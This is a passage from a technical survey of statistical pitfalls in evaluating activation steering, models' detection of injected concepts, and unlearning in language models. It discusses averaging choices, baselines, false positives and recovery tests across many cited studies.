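This slope equals the average of the slopes for individual prompts, so positive and negative slopes cancel, just as single effects do. It also combines the effects of adding and subtracting the vector. Suppose subtracting a vector lowers the logit difference by 3 per unit of strength, while adding it changes nothing. The slope is then 1.5, although the vector cannot increase the behaviour.

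In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) fit a separate line for each prompt before averaging. This leaves the average unchanged but also gives the spread across prompts, which they use to test whether an average effect is distinguishable from zero.

### What predicts wrong-way movement

Braun finds two properties of the training activations that predict how well a steering vector will work. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and each question's difference $a_i^+-a_i^-$. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the differences point in many directions, their average represents few of them well. Vectors with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable samples.

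The other is how well the vector separates the two kinds of activation. Braun projects them onto the line through their two means and computes

$$d'=\frac{|\mu^+-\mu^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group on that line. Two groups whose means lie 2 units apart score 4 if each has a standard deviation of 0.5, and only 1 if each has a standard deviation of 2.

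*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no such relationship. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, the separation between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with steering success. But Bas and Novak measured separation as the raw difference, without dividing by the spread, so groups with a large separation can still overlap heavily. They also had a judge model score free text, whereas Braun measured logits on multiple-choice questions. The two results are compatible, and Braun's predictors may not carry over to free text.

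The answer format may explain part of the problem. Braun cites earlier work that traced some of the unreliability to models' preferences for particular answer tokens, such as A over B. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested a related possibility with questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built vectors with the three labels attached to A, B and C in that order, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. Under the original assignment, the effect was 4.63 after subtracting the effect of random vectors. Under the five other assignments, the effect on the intended labels ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, while the effect on the original letters stayed between 3.00 and 4.13. Much of the original effect was therefore a preference for letters. The result varies by task, and on a dataset of moral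 judgements the vectors followed the labels' meaning more than the letters.

### Choosing the strength

Strong steering also damages free text. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the responses from 0 to 100 for the target trait, coherence and relevance to the question. Trait expression rose at first, peaked at low to moderate strength and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell across the whole range, approaching zero at the top. The averages exclude refusals and responses that the judge could not score, so at high strengths they may cover a different set of prompts than at low strengths.

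A trait score alone is weak evidence of which method is better. On personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting the same model scored 87.9. But across all categories, steered responses averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompted responses. Steering's small lead on personality traits probably came with much less coherent and relevant text.

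Researchers choose a steering strength in several ways. Braun and colleagues mostly fix it at 1. Ong and colleagues find the widest range over which the text does not degenerate and report the total change across it, so each behaviour has its own range. Others pick whichever strength gives the best score. With few prompts, the best score among many strengths is partly due to luck, so the reported score should come from prompts that were not used to choose the strength. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) do this in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods. For each concept, they try 14 strengths on ten instructions, pick the strength that scores best on five of them and report its score on the other five.

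Using the same strength for every method is no fairer. The same strength produces a different amount of disturbance with a longer vector, and the best strength can depend on the training data. Bas and Novak found that a "vegan" vector built from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed.

### Equal coherence, one combined score, or the whole curve

One remedy is to compare methods at equal coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, searched for steering strengths that brought average coherence close to a target, then interpolated the trait score at that target. They used two targets, a coherence of 80 out of 100 and the coherence that prompting achieves. The scores below are averages over three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) in Qwen2.5-7B.

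| Method | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Vector trained to make prompted responses likely, one layer | 69.5 | 51.8 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's best method, all layers | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | – | 71.6 |

The difference-of-means vector seems to beat prompting if one compares its 74.8 with 71.6, but at equal coherence it scores less than half as much. The order of the top two rows also reverses. Someone who reports a single coherence level has therefore partly chosen the winner. Equal averages can also come from different responses, since a coherence of 80 may mean that every response scores 80 or that four in five score 100 and the rest are gibberish. (Some studies of misalignment instead drop incoherent responses, which changes the denominator.)

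AxBench combines quality and effect in one number. A judge model gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for the concept ($c$), for relevance to the instruction ($r$) and for fluency ($f$), and the overall score is the harmonic mean

$$H=\frac{3}{1/c+1/r+1/f},$$

which counts as zero if any part is zero. A response that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and one that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets nothing. This prevents a method from winning by repeating the concept in unreadable text. However, a fluent, relevant answer without the concept also gets zero. The score can't distinguish a vector that does nothing from one that destroys the response, and a wrong-way effect cannot take it below zero.

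As with circuits, the order of averaging matters. Suppose one response has the concept but ignores the instruction, and another follows the instruction but lacks the concept. AxBench scores each response before averaging, so both get zero and the average is zero. Averaging each part of the score across the two responses first would give 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2, even though neither response is usable. AxBench's order is better for someone who needs usable responses.

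Ties can inflate win rates. Wu and colleagues also report each method's win rate against sparse autoencoder steering, counting a tie as half a win. One type of trained vector has an average score of only 0.026 out of 2 but a win rate of 34.3%. Most of that win rate probably comes from concepts on which both methods scored zero.

The remaining option is to show results at every strength. Wu and colleagues plot the concept score against the instruction score as strength varies, so a reader can compare methods at any level of instruction-following, and the ranking doesn't depend on a single choice of strength. But each point is still an average over prompts and concepts. If one behaviour scores 90 at low strength and 30 at high strength, and another does the reverse, the average is 60 at both strengths, though a user who tuned each behaviour separately would get 90. The averages also hide anti-steerable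 prompts. The curve is the most informative of the three options, because the equal-coherence scores can be read from it, but it should be reported with the share of prompts that got worse at each strength.

### Prompting as a baseline, and which concepts count

AxBench compares steering a model with prompting it. For prompting, another model writes an instruction to include the target concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. Prompting scored an average of 0.894 across two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, compared with 0.239 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.165 for sparse autoencoder latents.

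Expressing these scores as a share of the prompting score can be misleading. At layer 10 of the 2-billion-parameter model, difference of means scored 0.297 and prompting scored 0.698, a share of 43%. At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, difference of means scored slightly higher, at 0.322, but its share fell to 30% because the larger model was better at following instructions, which raised the prompting score to 1.075.

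Prompting no longer leads in every setting. At layer 20 of the smaller model, Heyman and Vandeputte's method scored 0.871 and prompting scored 0.731. At layer 20 of the larger model, the scores were 1.120 and 1.075. Both gains came from stronger expression of the concept. On the smaller model, answers also became noticeably less relevant, which can't be seen from the combined score alone.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers trained these models to follow instructions. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn whether a vector represents a concept, but it matters little to someone who wants to control a model and can use either method.

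The weak result for sparse autoencoders depends heavily on which latents enter the average. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, improved steering results two- to threefold by dropping latents with a low output score, which measures a latent's influence on what the model writes. Suppose 30 of 100 latents have an average steering score of 0.45 and the other 70 average 0.05. The overall average is 0.17, and dropping the 70 raises it to 0.45 without changing a single response. Selecting latents this way is legitimate if done before the test, and a user would surely want to do it. But the higher figure shows that some latents steer well, while AxBench measured how well one can steer towards a given list of concepts.

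Jørgensen and Hansen also changed the labels, matching latents to the tags people had put on posts in online question forums. They then applied the output score and kept the best 50 matches. The selected latents came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but not to the score for prompting. Wu and colleagues had suggested that poor automatic labels partly explained the low scores. But when they chose latents only by how well they detected each concept in labelled text, the average score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

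Jørgensen and Hansen say they also depart from AxBench by choosing a strength for each latent, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing one for each concept in AxBench too. The set of concepts and the labels are therefore more likely to explain the improvement.

### Steering only where a feature is active

The methods so far mostly add a vector everywhere. An alternative is to change the activations only where a particular latent is active. For example, engineers have used latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for matching text) in test code, and their method intervenes only when the model seems about to write one.

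A steering method that acts only on certain prompts can look harmless on average because most prompts don't trigger it. If it acts on 5% of prompts and spoils 40% of those responses, it spoils 2% of responses overall. A vector that acts on every prompt and spoils 10% of responses looks five times as harmful, although it is only a quarter as likely to spoil a response when it acts.

The 2% figure suits someone who will use the method on the same mix of prompts, and leaving other prompts alone is an advantage over an instruction included in every prompt. But the figure understates the harm on the prompts the method changes, and the average harm would rise on a mix with more code. Averaging over all prompts also dilutes the benefit, so a fair comparison needs to report the benefit and harm on the affected prompts, the share of prompts affected, and the misses, meaning prompts where the behaviour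 occurred but the latent stayed inactive.

Researchers should identify the affected prompts by running the unsteered model, so that the subset is fixed before steering. If they use the steered run instead, the first change alters the text that follows, which can reactivate the latent or keep it inactive.

The opposite problem arises when a test set gives a behaviour no chance to appear. Ong and colleagues therefore measured side effects on six kinds of prompt, from coding questions to borderline harmful requests. They counted only vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour, between 47 and 52 of 67 depending on the model. On average, each of these vectors significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. These figures exclude the side effects of vectors that did not reliably change their target behaviour.

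### Random directions as a baseline

A large average effect might also come from disturbing the model in almost any direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, tested this with a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with a mistaken user). The vector raised the average logit difference on 128 test items by 4.23, and they compared it with 960 random directions of three kinds.

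Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore scaled each vector so that all of them changed the model's word probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. They measured this change using KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ.

| Kind of random direction | 95th percentile of effects | Draws above 4.23 |
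|---|---|---|
| Any direction | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Mix of the eight main directions in which activations vary | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| The vector's own training differences, with signs flipped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Directions of the first kind had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the vector's 4.23. Subtracting this baseline leaves an effect of 3.11 for the vector. The size of this correction depends on the set-up. In the study by Ong and colleagues, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, while the median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25.

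The vector clearly beat the first two kinds of direction but narrowly failed against the third, with a p-value of (4 + 1) ÷ (320 + 1), or 0.016, against a threshold of 0.01 fixed in advance. All four draws that beat the vector pointed in nearly the same direction as it did, with cosine similarities above 0.80. This is because the training differences lie largely along one line, so adding them up after randomly flipping their signs gives a sum that still lies mostly along that line, pointing forwards or backwards. A quarter of the flipped directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original.

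This makes the third control hardest to beat when the training differences agree most, which is when Braun found steering most reliable. Narrowly failing to beat it is therefore weak evidence that the vector is unspecific. Luo and colleagues keep the negative verdict but recommend publishing the cosine similarities of the random directions with it. Reversing the vector changed the effect to −3.90, which a general disturbance would not explain.

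They also required a good result near the bottom of the distribution. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, although the average was +4.23, and it failed the comparison with all three kinds of random direction. However, they had not established how often the test would detect a vector that did protect the worst-affected items.

The choice of prompts mattered even more in a follow-up with 64 facts. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each fact, one where the user gets it wrong and one where the user gets it right, and tested two models with two scoring methods each. In all four combinations, steering raised the score when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right, which suggests that steering made the models more likely to contradict users in general. If the test set had included only mistaken users, all four would have looked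 like successes.

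## Whether models notice injected concepts, and at which settings

Researchers can also use steering vectors to test whether a model can tell that someone has altered its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations. Lindsey added a vector for a concept such as bread on some trials, and asked on every trial whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about. The bread vector was the model's activation for the prompt "Tell me about bread" minus its average activation for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread".

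A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes responses in which the model writes about bread, for example, and then infers from its own text that bread was the injected concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. Without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

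Lindsey scores each model by subtracting its false positive rate from its rate of correct identification. Opus 4 and 4.1 scored highest. Some versions trained to avoid refusals had many false positives, and no base model (one not trained as an assistant) scored above zero.

### Detection, naming and success over all trials

A single study can produce very different headline figures. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into Google's Gemma 3 27B, with 100 trials per concept.

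| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean detection rate | 38.2% |
| Median detection rate | 30.0% |
| Concepts detected on at least 90% of trials | 55 of 500 |
| Concepts never detected | 63 of 500 |
| Correct naming, given detection | 46.9% for rarely detected concepts, 66.1% for those detected at least 90% of the time |

The mean detection rate is a poor guide to any particular concept because many concepts have rates near the top or bottom of the range. For example, the model always detected garlic and never detected silk.

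None of these figures is the share of all trials on which the model both detected and named the concept. For concept $c$, let $d_c$ be the detection rate and $n_c$ the share of detections with the right name. The overall success rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} d_c\,n_c,$$

where a concept that is never detected contributes zero. Multiplying the average detection rate by the average naming rate gives a different answer if the two are related. Suppose a model detects one concept in 90 of 100 trials and names it in 60 of them, and detects another in 10 of 100 and names it in 4. It succeeds on 64 of 200 trials, or 32%. But the average detection rate is 50% and the average naming rate is 53%, and their product is only 27%. The product is too low because the concept with more detections also has the better naming rate, as in the Gemma results. (Pooling all detections before computing the naming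 rate gives 64%, and half of that is the correct 32%.)

For Gemma, the published naming rates imply an overall success rate of roughly 18% to 25%. That figure counts the 63 undetected concepts as failures, whereas any average of naming rates excludes them because they have no naming rate.

The rate at which a model names the concept, given that it detected an injection, is also measured on a subset of trials formed after the injection, and it can fall while the model improves. Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations. At a lower injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and overall success from 4.6% to 24.1%. Naming given detection fell from 43% to 38%, presumably because the added detections included concepts that were harder to name. The paper's summary gives the gain in detection as "+53%", meaning percentage points.

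False positives rose from 0% to 7.3% after the same change. Detection minus false positives is 56.5 points, but Lindsey's score is only 16.8. Its first term requires the model to name the injected concept correctly, while its second counts any claim of detection. This stricter score is useful for testing whether a model can report what was injected, but it can understate how well the model distinguishes altered runs from normal ones.

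Macar and colleagues count unreadable answers as failures to detect, while Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, leave them out. Leaving them out shrinks the denominator, so the same responses give a higher detection rate. Lederman and Mahowald also kept only strengths at which detection reached at least 25% at some layer, so they excluded settings partly because of the detection rates those settings produced.

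### Choosing the layer and strength

Detection varies enormously with the setting. In the 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, Lederman and Mahowald found rates from 3.6% to 53.9% depending on the layer. Researchers therefore try many settings and often report the best one. As with steering strengths, the best score is partly luck if it comes from the trials used to choose the setting. With true success rates $p_j$ and measured rates $\hat p_j$,

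$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \hat p_j\big]\;\ge\;\max_j p_j.$$

If the true detection rate is 20% at each of 35 settings and a researcher runs 50 independent trials at each, the highest measured rate will average about 32%. This overestimate is usually smaller in real experiments, where true rates differ and the same concepts appear at every setting, and it shrinks with more trials. When the score is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, choosing the best setting inflates only the true-positive rate, because trials without an injection have no layer or strength to choose.

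Held-out concepts remove this bias, as held-out instructions do in AxBench. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tried seven layers and five strengths on 50 concepts in Gemma 3 27B. The best setting succeeded on 38.0% of those concepts and on 33.0% of 100 others. With samples of this size, the drop could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that the first figure was inflated, but the second is the safer estimate. The paper's main figure, 34.7%, pools all 150 concepts, including the 50 used to choose the setting.

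Other studies use partial versions of this remedy:

- Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, searched for the best setting and then collected new responses at it. This removes luck in the sampling of words, but if the concepts stay the same, the setting may still suit those concepts in particular.
- Macar and colleagues trained an extra vector on 400 concepts to improve the model's reports. On 100 other concepts it raised detection by 74.7 points and overall success by 54.7. However, those gains are for the layer that did best on the same 100 concepts, so the test was held out from the training but not from the choice of layer.
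- Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, chose the layer and strength on separate calibration data. They then kept only the 300 concepts with the highest calibration accuracy and drew their test concepts from those. The test results are free of luck from the choice of setting, but they apply to concepts that the model handles well.

The best setting is still the right one to report when the question is whether an ability exists. Lindsey claims that models can make accurate reports, even if inconsistently. An average over all settings would depend on how many overly weak or strong ones the researcher included, and testing ten more layers where injection doesn't work would lower the average without any change in the model.

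Searching many settings is also unlikely to produce a result like Lindsey's by luck. If the true rate were 3% at every setting, 50 trials would yield 10 or more successes only about twice in a million attempts, so even a search over 100 settings would almost never find such a result. But the 20% rate estimates how often Opus 4.1 succeeds once the researcher has found a good setting. It is weak evidence of how often the model would notice an arbitrary change to its activations.

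The best setting can also change with the task. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose layer 37 using a blank grey image. When the image showed an unrelated object, success at that layer fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. At layer 33, the model correctly reported both the object and the injected concept on 9% of trials.

### False positives and a bias towards "yes"

A high detection rate means little if the model also claims to detect thoughts when nobody has injected any. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept while the model processed an earlier exchange, removed the vector, and then measured the probability that the model would answer "yes". Their accuracy measure gives equal weight to trials with and without an injection:

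$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\big[P(\text{yes}\mid\text{injection})+P(\text{no}\mid\text{no injection})\big].$$

This equals 50% plus half the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. A model that always says "yes" therefore scores 50%, even though it "detects" every injection.

They also added a document to the prompt explaining how a model could access its earlier internal states. The document raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 points. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, as false positives reached 97%. The formula implies that the model still said "yes" on about 73% of injected trials. It was therefore about 24 points less likely to say "yes" after an injection than without one, although the 73% would look like a success if reported alone.

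Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested 24 combinations of prompt wording and document, and Qwen's best figures came from different combinations. The 39.9% detection rate came from the accurate description of the experiment with the explanatory document. The highest accuracy, 84%, came from a vague question padded with meaningless Latin filler. Qwen was best at identifying concepts from a list when given a poetic prompt with a text about human psychology, scoring 1.66 bits of information out of a possible 3.17. It scored 1.05 bits with the prompt that gave 39.9% detection.

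A false-positive rate of zero also applies only to the prompts used to measure it. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10 and found no false positives, but the label "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma claim to detect apples. Zou and colleagues asked models which of ten marked words, if any, had received an injection. Without an injection, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly picked a word on 3% of trials when the answer labels were letters in order, and on 87% when they were digits in shuffled order.

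Trials without an injection also cannot show whether injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found an apparent detection accuracy of 97.3% in Llama-3.1-8B at the best of 40 settings, after adjusting for the model's initial preference for "no". They then asked unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the best setting, the logit gap between "yes" and "no" rose by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for the unrelated ones. Across all settings, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. The adjustment also hides the fact that the model still preferred "no" on average after the rise, because the gap started at −3.96.

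*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same correlation for the same model, with whether 1 + 1 = 3 as the control question, but interprets it as evidence of genuine sensitivity because the average control signal was close to zero. Hahami and colleagues' reading is more convincing, because if the answers to both questions shift together, the shift can't be specific to the question about injected thoughts.

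The bias is not universal. Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions in Opus 4.1 at the strength used for the main result. But those were simple factual questions, which may be too easy a control. Lederman and Mahowald kept the wording of the experiment but asked Qwen3 about things that could not be true. At one of its better settings, the model said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Without an injection, it had made no false claims in 30 trials of the standard question. The rate for real injections was higher than for either absurd question, so some of the effect remains, but subtracting a false-positive rate of zero would overstate it.

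Singh and colleagues added a different control, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B very rarely reported an injection on ordinary control trials, but often did so on trials with this prompt. They did not reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection, even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers. The models may therefore be detecting that something is unusual, rather than detecting a change to their activations.

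Asking a model where an injection occurred avoids the bias towards answering "yes". Hahami and colleagues tested a small Llama model whose yes-or-no answers showed no real detection, but it could pick the altered sentence out of ten with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Detection without knowledge of the content

A model can notice an injection with little ability to identify the concept. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen3 claimed to detect an injection but named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those wrong guesses (not of all detections) were "apple". When they stopped injecting before the model began its answer, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at middle and late layers. This suggests that many of the correct names come from continued steering rather than from the initial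 detection.

Correctly naming an injected concept is, on its own, weak evidence that a model noticed it, because steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to write "bread". Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured this effect by asking the model for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts.

| Model | Claims detection | Detects and names the exact word | Says the word when asked for any word |
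|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |

Qwen3-VL-8B has a higher detection rate than Gemma, but Gemma has a much higher success rate over all trials and is the only one of the two to beat its steering baseline. Qwen detected 61.3% of injected concepts, but claimed a detection on only 9.3% of trials with random vectors and on none without an injection, so a readiness to say "yes" doesn't fully explain its detection rate. It seems to detect injections with almost no access to their content.

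### The comparison words

The vector for a concept also depends on the words whose average activation researchers subtract. Macar and colleagues used 100 common nouns, while Zou and colleagues used general English vocabulary. If $h_c$ is the activation for concept $c$, and $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$ are the averages for two sets of comparison words, then

$$(h_c-\bar h_B)-(h_c-\bar h_A)=\bar h_A-\bar h_B.$$

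The right-hand side doesn't contain $c$, so switching from one set to the other adds the same vector to every concept vector. For example, subtracting an average over nouns from the vector for "bread" removes most of what nouns have in common, while subtracting an average over all kinds of words removes less of it. Using more words makes the average more stable but doesn't settle which kinds of words to include.

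The part that all the concept vectors share could affect detection for every concept at once. Macar and colleagues found one direction that separates concepts the model usually detects from those it usually misses. When they took the easily detected concepts and replaced their component along that direction with values from the usually missed ones, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. A set of comparison words that shifts every vector along this direction could plausibly raise or lower the reported detection rate without any change in the model. Repeating the trials with vectors built from several sets of comparison words would measure the size of this effect.

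## How much knowledge unlearning removes

Unlearning changes a model's weights, so the knowledge should be gone whenever anyone uses the model, whereas steering changes the model only while someone adds the vector. Developers want to remove private data, copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge, such as how to build biological weapons.

The forget set is the part of the training data that the model should lose, and the retain set is everything else. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains that unlearning should ideally produce a model that behaves like one trained on the retain set alone. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes an early method that divided the training data into shards, so that a deletion request meant retraining only the affected parts. This is rarely practical for large language models, so most methods train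 the finished model a little further. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse to make the text of the forget set less likely. Researchers then have to judge how close the result is to a model trained on the retain set alone, usually without being able to build that model for comparison.

### Points, shares and guessing

Suppose a model answers 64% of four-option questions about the forget set correctly before unlearning and 34% afterwards.

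| Figure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 30 percentage points | 64 − 34 |
| 47% of the original score | 30 ÷ 64 |
| 77% of the score above chance | 30 ÷ (64 − 25) |

The third figure has a simple interpretation. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, its accuracy is

$$a=k+\frac{1-k}{4},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{a-0.25}{0.75}.$$

On a four-option test, correcting for random guessing turns an accuracy of 64% into 52 known answers in 100, and an accuracy of 34% into 12. Unlearning has therefore removed 40 of the 52, or 77%. The relative drop in accuracy, 47%, understates this loss because it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Even a model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, a drop of only 61%. The correction is a simplification, since a model may be able to rule out one or two wrong options without knowing the answer.

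A score below 25% is a sign of remaining knowledge rather than better forgetting. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal as complete if the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different had the true answer to a question been different. A model that scores 10% fails this test because it avoids the right answer, yet the chance-corrected formula would rate it as 138% forgotten (54 ÷ 39). Someone who crossed out the model's choice and picked at random from the other three options would be right 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, anyone could find every right answer by reversing the choices of a model that is always wrong. One method that Deeb and Roger tested trains the model on each of the wrong options, which could easily produce such avoidance.

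Low scores can also result from chance or from how a study marks invalid answers. Pure guessing on 100 four-option questions usually scores between about 17% and 33%. Marking gibberish and refusals as wrong also lowers the score, so a study should count invalid answers separately.

The floor is whatever a model that never saw the forget set scores on the same test, so it isn't always 25%. An image classifier trained without any pictures of aeroplanes never outputs "aeroplane", so its accuracy on aeroplanes is 0%, and that is the correct target for unlearning.

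### Facts the model never knew

Including questions that the model could not answer before unlearning makes the drop in accuracy smaller. In the example, the model did not know the answers to 48 of the 100 questions, so unlearning had no knowledge to remove there. If the model had known only 20 answers, losing the same 77% of them would have lowered its accuracy by less than 12 points.

A more serious problem arises when the unlearning itself includes facts the model doesn't know. Someone who asks a company to delete their personal details can't see which ones the model has memorised. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They chose 20 authors and divided 15 facts about each into three groups of five: facts the model learned and the request included, facts it learned but the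 request left out, and facts it never saw but the request included. The model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, also learned 20 facts about each of the other 180 authors. The researchers then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent on two versions of the request and measured the average probability the model gave to the right answers.

| Facts | Before | Request with known facts only | Request with never-seen facts added |
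|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but left out | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding never-seen facts to the request barely changed the result for the known facts in it but did a lot of damage elsewhere. Facts about other authors can serve as a baseline for that general damage. The known facts in the request ended 0.346 below this baseline after the first request but only 0.120 below it after the second, so most of the apparent forgetting in the second case was general damage to the model. The second request was also twice as long, and a request lengthened with more known facts instead would have been a useful comparison. But Kim and colleagues found that the updates for never-seen facts conflicted with the retain set far more than the updates for known facts did, which supports their explanation.

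The first request shows the opposite mismatch. The forgetting did not spread to the rest of what the model knew about a person, because known facts that the request left out became hardly less likely than facts about unrelated authors. The average probability fell by 69% over the requested facts and by 53% over everything the model knew about the 20 authors.

Such mismatches are hard to avoid without the training data. Kim and colleagues compared three ways of writing a forget set from a model's own output. When a model recalled questions and answers about each author, 91% of the resulting facts lay outside the set the target model had trained on. An existing method that prompts for descriptive text gave 68%. Their own method gave 54%. It asks the target model to list what it remembers, splits the list into single facts and drops those the model doesn't repeat consistently. Loss on the retain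 set rose by 3.53, 0.31 and 0.11 respectively, from a starting level of 0.45. The shares are probably too high, because the matching was strict. For example, a question about the city where an author lives did not match a training answer that gave the same city as the author's birthplace.

### Keeping only the questions answered correctly

To exclude facts the model never knew, researchers usually keep only the questions it answers correctly before unlearning, as circuit researchers also do. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this filter when testing whether emphasising key words in a prompt recovers unlearned answers. The subset is fixed beforehand, but one correct answer does not prove that the model knows the fact.

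In the running example, the model knows 52 answers and guesses 12 of the other 48 correctly, so the filter keeps 64 questions. If the same model retakes the test with fresh guesses and no intervention, it gets the 52 it knows and about 3 of the 12 it had guessed correctly. Its score on the kept questions falls from 64 to about 55, an apparent loss of 14%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases chosen for a high score tend to score lower next time because part of the first score was luck.

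After unlearning, the model knows 12 of the 64 answers and correctly guesses about 13 of the remaining 52, for a total of 25. That is 61% below the original 64, but 9 of the 39 lost answers were lucky guesses that would have been lost on a retest even without unlearning. Using the retest score of 55 as the baseline and subtracting the 16 correct answers expected from blind guessing from both scores gives a loss of (55 − 25) ÷ (55 − 16), or 77%, the same as without the filter.

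Rerunning the test may not reveal the problem. In the many evaluations that always take the model's most likely answer, the untouched model repeats its lucky guesses and scores 64 out of 64 again. Unlearning changes the weights and so changes the guesses, which means only the altered model's score drops, and the drop looks like forgetting. Shuffling the answer options before the rerun changes the untouched model's guesses too.

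Repeating the pre-test corrects the problem more fully. If researchers shuffle the options each time and keep only questions that the model answers correctly three times, fewer than one of the 48 unknown questions should get through (48 ÷ 64 = 0.75). But a question that the model answers correctly 80% of the time would get through only about half the time, so the result mostly covers firmly known facts. With only two pre-tests, researchers can use the first to choose the questions and the second to measure the baseline score.

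### Recovery tests

An unlearned model may fail a test because the knowledge is gone or because it has become harder to reach. Recovery tests try to distinguish the two by retraining the model briefly and checking whether it answers correctly again.

Deeb and Roger designed theirs so that the retraining would not give the answers away. They collected facts that say little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearned all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts (628) and tested it on the other 157. If the model had only learned to withhold this kind of fact, retraining on some of them should bring back the rest. They report

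$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

The same retraining on both sides cancels general effects, such as practice with the question format, but a model that recovers nothing still gets a positive score. The alternative is to divide the regained accuracy by the amount lost. One of their experiments shows the difference between the two measures. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge was certainly still there. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

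| Denominator | Calculation | Recovered | If retraining had done nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83 ÷ 98 | 85% | 36% |
| Amount lost | (83 − 35) ÷ (98 − 35) | 76% | 0% |

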